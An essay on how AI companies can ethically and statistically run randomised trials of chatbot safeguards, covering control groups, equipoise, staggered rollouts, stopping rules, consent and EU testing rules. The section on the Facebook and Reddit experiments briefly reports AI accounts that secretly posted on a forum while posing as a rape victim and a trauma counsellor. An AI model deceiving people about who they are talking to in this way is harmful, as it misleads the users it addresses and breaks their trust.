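If a new fertiliser adds 2 bushels per acre, a farmer loses 2 bushels on every acre kept on the old one as a control, and can decide whether the knowledge is worth the loss. In a trial of an AI safeguard, the company makes that decision and its users bear the loss. A suicidal user in the control arm may get a reply that helps them hurt themselves, when the company was already giving other people a better version. If the user dies, the loss is permanent, whereas a farmer can make up for a poor harvest the next year. The user probably doesn't know about the trial. Those most at risk include teenagers and people in crisis, who are badly placed to judge such a risk even if someone explains it.

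The company also expects the safeguard to work, or it would not have built it. If the company is right, every week of the trial exposes people in the comparison group to harm that the safeguard could have prevented.

### Why an untested safeguard is also a risk

The expectation that a safeguard will help is sometimes wrong. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) describe a test in which Pearson Education added encouraging messages to its teaching software for some students. Students who didn't get the messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have given the messages to everyone.

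A safeguard can backfire too. A chatbot that refuses to talk about suicide may drive a user to a website that encourages it. A company that releases an unproven safeguard to everyone is still trying it out on people who haven't agreed to it, and without a control group it will learn little. In a 2019 talk, Meyer argued that organisations able to randomise often have an ethical obligation to experiment. *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* makes a similar case in medicine, where random allocation can protect patients from unvalidated treatments.

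This reply works only while there is real doubt about which arm is better, which medical ethicists call equipoise. The doubt should exist among experts generally, because the team that built a safeguard nearly always has a favourite. It should also be about the overall effect, not just the harm that the safeguard targets, so it should take in wrongful refusals and users who leave. A company could ask outside clinicians to predict the result before the trial. If nearly all of them expect the same arm to do better, and have good evidence for it, the company can't claim equipoise.

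A company can also estimate how many harmful conversations a control arm will allow. Confirming that a safeguard cuts harmful conversations from 12 to 9 per 100,000 takes about 1.8 million conversations in each arm. If the safeguard works, it would have prevented about 55 of the harmful conversations in the control arm. That number doesn't depend on the size of the service, although a small service takes longer to complete the trial. The benefit of knowing whether the safeguard works is greater for a larger service. At 100 million conversations a month, a safeguard this good prevents about 100 harmful conversations a day. A company that trusts a useless safeguard, and so stops looking for a good one, therefore allows more preventable harmful conversations in a day than the whole trial would have.

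Whether 55 is acceptable depends on the harm. It may be acceptable if the conversations contain flattery or bad financial advice, but not if many of them end in serious injury.

### What people dislike about experiments

Even a trial with equipoise may anger the public. Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. People rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting up posters scored 4.35, but an experiment to compare the two scored 2.74. The researchers found the same pattern in eight of nine topics. In the four experiments where they analysed people's comments, 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the participants.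 Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a universal policy made that complaint, though nobody had been asked about the policy either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, suggest a simpler explanation, that people object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies in it. If 30 per cent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 per cent can't eat peanuts, 60 per cent will object to an experiment that serves one or the other, even if nobody objects to experiments as such. Each person in the original studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues used new data to estimate how ratings of the two policies were correlated. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for each person's less favoured policy. They did not reanalyse the other two scenarios, but thought both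 were badly designed because the experiment versions included troubling details that the others did not. In the hospital experiment, a director held back a possibly life-saving measure for no stated reason. In the experiment on blood pressure drugs, a doctor was unsure how to treat patients and might have been breaking the law.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Many disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. The argument continued in 2023. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found the aversion in only one of their seven studies, the one that copied the original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust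 empirical phenomenon*, replied that the other six studies had changed many things at once, so nobody could tell which change mattered, and that some of their measures did show aversion.

Disapproval of experiments may also matter less when people have to choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked for the most moral way to run it, 39 per cent of people picked an experiment. In another group, whose choices could decide the outcome for 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the experiment, as did 67 per cent of 75 policy-makers and practitioners. However, participants could earn money by later predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information, and the choice put nobody at risk of injury.

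Some people probably dislike experiments as such, but how many depends heavily on the scenario and the question they are asked. Nearly everyone dislikes an experiment with a bad arm, so a company should expect strong objections to a trial that leaves suicidal users with no safeguard, and fewer to one that compares two reasonable safeguards.

### Designs that withhold less

A company can reduce this harm with a holdback, releasing the safeguard to nearly everyone and keeping a small random group on the old version for a short time. With a 5 per cent holdback, the company in the earlier example needs about 1.1 million conversations without the safeguard instead of 1.8 million, and withholding it would lead to an expected 33 harmful conversations instead of 55. At 100 million conversations a month, this would take about a week. But to get the full benefit, the company would have to grade about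 21 million conversations from the larger group. A week is also too short to show whether the safeguard's effect fades, as the effect of Twitter's prompts did.

A company can avoid having an unprotected group by comparing two active safeguards. This shows which is better but not whether either is better than nothing. The difference is also likely to be smaller than between a safeguard and none, so the trial has to be larger. If one version leaves 10 harmful conversations per 100,000 and the other leaves 9, detecting the difference takes about 15 million conversations in each arm. The worse arm will contain about 150 harmful conversations that the better version would have prevented, nearly three times the 55 in the trial with an unprotected group. However, the extra risk to each user is much smaller, and the company cannot know beforehand which version is worse.

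Farmers often compare several rates of fertiliser instead of comparing fertiliser with none. A company can similarly compare classifier thresholds, such as 0.80 and 0.60, to measure what it gains by being stricter. This comparison shows little about what would happen with no classifier, because both arms block conversations that score above 0.80, which are probably the most dangerous.

The company can also randomise only the ambiguous cases, though the result then applies only to those cases. It reroutes every conversation that scores above 0.80 to a safer model, leaves alone everything below 0.60, and reroutes those in between only for users in the treatment arm. Clear emergencies get the safeguard in both arms. Equipoise is also most plausible in the middle range, and the company can check this by having clinicians read a sample. If they disagree about whether rerouting would help, there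 is real doubt, but if they nearly all agree, the range is too wide.

Doctors make similar exceptions when they decline to enrol certain patients in a trial. *Clinical reasoning in pragmatic trial randomization*, an interview study, recommends finding out beforehand which patients doctors will decline to enrol. An AI company can write the exceptions into its software, so that staff do not make them case by case in ways that differ between the arms.

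### A staggered release in four steps

In a staggered release, everyone eventually gets the safeguard, and the company randomly chooses who gets it first. This is easiest to justify when the company can't give it to everyone at once, for example because it is still training staff to review flagged conversations. Statisticians call the design a stepped wedge when groups switch one after another until all have the safeguard.

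The table shows four groups of users over five weeks, with invented rates of harmful conversations per 100,000. An S marks the weeks when a group has the safeguard.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 11 S | 13 S | 12 S | 14 S |
| B | 10 | 11 | 9 S | 8 S | 10 S |
| C | 12 | 13 | 15 | 10 S | 12 S |
| D | 16 | 17 | 19 | 18 | 16 S |
| Mean | 13 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 13 |

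The average is 13 in the first week and 13 in the last, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that the safeguard did nothing. The usual model separates three influences:

*rate = group effect + period effect + safeguard effect (if the group has it) + error*

The group effect allows for lasting differences, such as group D's high rate. The period effect allows for anything that affects all the groups in a given week. Between weeks 1 and 2, group A's rate fell by 3 while the others rose by 1, so the safeguard reduced the rate by 4. The other two switches give the same estimate. When B switched, its rate fell by 2 while C's and D's rose by 2, and when C switched, its rate fell by 5 while D's fell by 1. Harm was rising for other reasons, and by week 5 the rise had cancelled out the benefit.

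Real rates also vary by chance. Suppose chance adds independent variation, with a standard deviation of 2, to each figure in the table. Managers are pleased with group A's first week and want to give everyone else the safeguard in week 3.

| Schedule | Standard error of the safeguard's effect | Possible random orders |
|---|---|---|
| One group a week, as planned | 1.6 | 24 |
| Group A in week 2, everyone else in week 3 | 2.6 | 4 |
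| Everyone in week 3 | Cannot be estimated | 1 |

Under the original plan, an effect of 4 is about 2.4 standard errors. If the company rushes the rollout after the first step, the same effect is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the estimate rests on one group in one week. The loss is even clearer in a randomisation test, where the smallest possible p-value rises from about 4 per cent with 24 possible orders to 25 per cent with only four. If everyone switches together, the safeguard effect and the period effect begin in the same week, and no analysis of these figures can separate them.

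Rushing protects people sooner if the safeguard works. If each group has a million conversations a week, the full schedule leads to 240 more harmful conversations than giving everyone the safeguard in week 2, and the rushed schedule leads to 120 more. The company should decide before the trial starts whether the extra precision is worth the additional harm, because managers will be tempted to rush after any good first week, even if the result was due to chance.

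Week 5 adds little because no group is still waiting, and leaving it out would increase the variance by only a fifth. The model also assumes that the safeguard works at once and equally well from then on. If users gradually learn to get round it, harm rises again in the groups that switched early. The analysis partly uses these early groups as a comparison for later ones, so later switches look more effective than they are. The analyst can avoid this by comparing each new group only with groups still waiting.

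Users at the highest risk should not have to wait for the safeguard. The company can give it to them immediately and randomise the order in which everyone else receives it, but the trial will then not measure the safeguard's effect on the people who need it most.

### When to stop a trial

If one arm is clearly doing worse, the company should not continue the experiment just to complete the plan. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they are significant makes a false positive more likely, because random variation could produce a significant result at any check. If the arms do not really differ and the company tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 8 per cent with two equally spaced checks of the accumulating data, 14 per cent with five and 19 per cent with ten.

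Group sequential methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table gives two well-known rules for five looks, each of which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent. Its figures are for the trial of a safeguard that cuts harm by a quarter, which needs about 220 harmful conversations in the control arm.

| Look | Harmful conversations expected so far, without and with the safeguard | Pocock's rule: standard errors needed to stop | O'Brien and Fleming's rule: standard errors needed to stop |
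|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44, 33 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 88, 66 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 132, 99 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 176, 132 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 220, 165 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

If the second look shows 88 harmful conversations without the safeguard and 48 with it, the gap is 3.4 standard errors. Either rule would stop the trial, and everyone would get the safeguard. If it shows 88 and 58, the gap is 2.5 standard errors, and only Pocock's rule would stop the trial. People therefore get the safeguard sooner under Pocock's rule when the effect is large. But a trial that runs to the end under Pocock's rule has to be about 23 per cent larger than one with a single look, compared with about 3 per cent larger under O'Brien and Fleming's. A company that wants to check the results every day can use methods that stay valid however often it looks, but these generally require more data.

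Trials that stop early tend to overestimate the benefit, because a lucky run makes stopping more likely. The 45 per cent reduction in the first example is probably too high. Stopping early also leaves less time to measure burdens and effects that take time to appear.

The rule need not be symmetrical. A company can pause at weaker evidence that the safeguard is making things worse, then read the conversations before deciding whether to withdraw it. If a trial has several arms, the company can drop the worst and continue with the others. *What are the views of those participating in a trial* suggests considering this for future studies of vertigo after a head injury. Staff in that trial had worried about the safety of patients who received only advice, but most of those patients who finished the study reported little effect on their recovery. Staff unease is a reason to look at the data, but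 it does not show that the control arm is doing worse.

Someone outside the product team should apply the rules. Medical trials often have an independent monitoring board that sees the results for each arm while the people running the trial do not. A board for an AI trial might include a clinician, a statistician and someone who represents users. It would need the power to stop the trial and should review serious incidents as they occur, since a single death could matter more than the total number of incidents. The company can also give its best available response in both arms whenever someone seems to be in immediate danger. This will shrink the measured effect, but people in the control arm will still get help in an emergency.

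### Where no control group is defensible

A company should give a safeguard to everyone at once if it is likely to prevent severe and irreversible harm and inconveniences users little, rather than withhold it from some users to better estimate its effect. Strong prior evidence can also end equipoise (real uncertainty about which version is better). Suppose that, when past conversations are replayed, the old model gives usable instructions for making a poison in 40 of 1,000 conversations and the new one in none, with no increase in refusals of harmless questions. A live control group would add little to that evidence and would give some users dangerous instructions.

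A legal duty can be enough to rule out withholding a safeguard from a comparison group. For example, a company can't turn off its filter for child sexual abuse material for half its users, however uncertain it is about the filter's accuracy.

The company can still compare two versions that both meet the required standard, or randomise cases near the threshold if the law allows. Replay, shadow running and attempts to break the system put no users at risk. Non-randomised comparisons from live use and measurements of earlier steps towards a catastrophe can add some evidence, but they have the weaknesses already described.

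These exceptions are narrower than they may appear. Suicide is serious, but that is not evidence that a particular wording of a warning prevents it. If experts disagree about which of two wordings is better, comparing them is safer for future users than choosing one by instinct.

### Consent after the Facebook and Reddit experiments

One of two disputes that have shaped opinion about experiments on people online concerns a Facebook study published in 2014. For one week, Facebook changed the amount of positive or negative language in the news feeds of about 700,000 randomly chosen users to find out whether emotions spread. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* calls the study "now-infamous". Facebook had relied on its general data policy for consent, and the journal that published the study later added an expression of concern about informed consent and the lack of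 a chance to opt out. Meyer and colleagues include the episode among cases where people objected to a test of policies they might otherwise have accepted. Dietvorst and colleagues think people objected to what Facebook did to users, and would have objected even without a comparison.

In 2025 it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments to test how persuasive AI could be. Some posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project and advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After moderators complained and Reddit threatened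 legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

A safeguard trial can avoid the worst of what happened on Reddit, because it does not have to deceive anyone about whom they are talking to. It may be more like the Facebook study, because most users of online services don't know when they are in a test. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that, for sensitive subjects, researchers should consider asking for consent or, if that would spoil the experiment, explaining the experiment to participants afterwards. US federal rules on human research mostly cover work that the government funds or regulates, so they often don't apply to a company's internal tests.

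Individual consent does not suit every safeguard trial. People who are trying to make a weapon will not volunteer for a trial of a weapons filter, so a trial limited to volunteers would show little about them. The company can instead announce publicly that it tests safeguards, let people opt out, and keep the unprotected group as small as possible. For longer trials that involve questionnaires or health records, it should ask each person for consent. Children need additional protection, including a parent's agreement where the law requires it.

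Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of Meyer's talk suggests that, when inviting patients to join a trial, researchers tell them nobody knows whether A or B is better and ask them to help find out. But in *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research*, patients were less willing to join a hypothetical trial when its description mentioned this uncertainty. A company should still mention the uncertainty, since it is the main justification for the trial, and accept that fewer people may agree.

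### The European Union's rules on real-world testing

*Article 60* of the EU's AI Act sets rules for testing AI on the public, but they don't cover most trials of chatbot safeguards. The rules apply to tests of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, before they go on the market. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, and a trial in a live service takes place after launch. The rules could well apply to a company testing a safeguard in a new recruitment tool before launching it.

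In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the testing rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, and it extended them to some regulated products. But it also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so until those apply it may be unclear which tests need approval.

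Where Article 60 of the EU AI Act does apply, the company must submit a plan to a national authority, which has 30 days to respond. In countries whose law allows it, no response counts as approval. The test can last up to six months, or a year if the company explains why it needs longer. Under *Article 61*, participants must give informed consent before they take part, except in some law enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company must report serious incidents and is liable for damage under ordinary law.

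Another condition is that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A recruiter can reconsider a rejected application, but nobody can undo a dangerous reply once someone has acted on it. A company whose trial falls outside Article 60 could still use that condition to decide which harms it is willing to risk by withholding a safeguard from the control arm.

The testing plan required by Article 60 of the EU AI Act must describe the test's methodology, but the Act does not require a control group or an estimate of the system's effects. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act leaves EU data protection law in force. A company therefore needs a lawful basis for using people's conversations in a trial, even one outside Article 60.

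### Evidence that outsiders can check

A company that runs its own trial, grades the results and profits from a good outcome will find it hard to convince outsiders. It helps to register the plan publicly before the trial, as OpenAI did with its replay forecasts. The plan should state the main outcome, the sample size and the stopping rule. Readers can then check whether the company changed the plan after seeing the data, though registration does not show that the plan is good.

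Companies also need to publish trials that find no benefit. If they test 40 safeguards that do nothing, on average one will show a significant reduction in harm by chance. If they publish only that trial, readers won't know about the other 39. Publishing only significant results also makes safeguards that do work look better than they are. If the real effect is as large as one standard error, about one trial in six will show a significant benefit, and those trials will overstate the effect by a factor of 2.5 on average.

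Publishing the data lets critics check the analysis too. Dietvorst and colleagues could challenge Meyer and colleagues' conclusions because Meyer's team had posted its data. Chatbot conversations are too private to publish, but a pilot by Anthropic (2026) offers a partial solution. Three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. A tool had Claude answer their questions about each conversation, and they received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. They could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

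None of the three studies appears to have used random assignment. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release so that it could compare usage in the two periods, with the usual weaknesses of such comparisons.

The tool could probably support a randomised trial with little modification. Researchers can already ask for facts that ordinary software computes, such as the number of messages in a conversation. If the company recorded each conversation's arm in the same way, outsiders could compare harm between the arms without reading anything private. Rare harms would be hard to compare. The tool drops any group of conversations below a minimum size, so a harm might be common enough to appear in one arm but not in the other. Anthropic warns that the tool can overstate problems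 when a question requires Claude to find one in every conversation. Anthropic also withheld some descriptions of how users got round safeguards, which a study of misuse would particularly need.

Outside auditors may soon have closer access, as the White House said in December 2026 that six US companies had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. Anthropic's research programme does not require evidence that a safeguard caused a fall in harm, and an auditor could confirm that a company has a safeguard and monitors it without learning how much harm it prevents. To check a claim that the safeguard reduced harm, the auditor would need the registered plan, the record of who was in which arm, and a random sample of conversations from both arms to grade independently.
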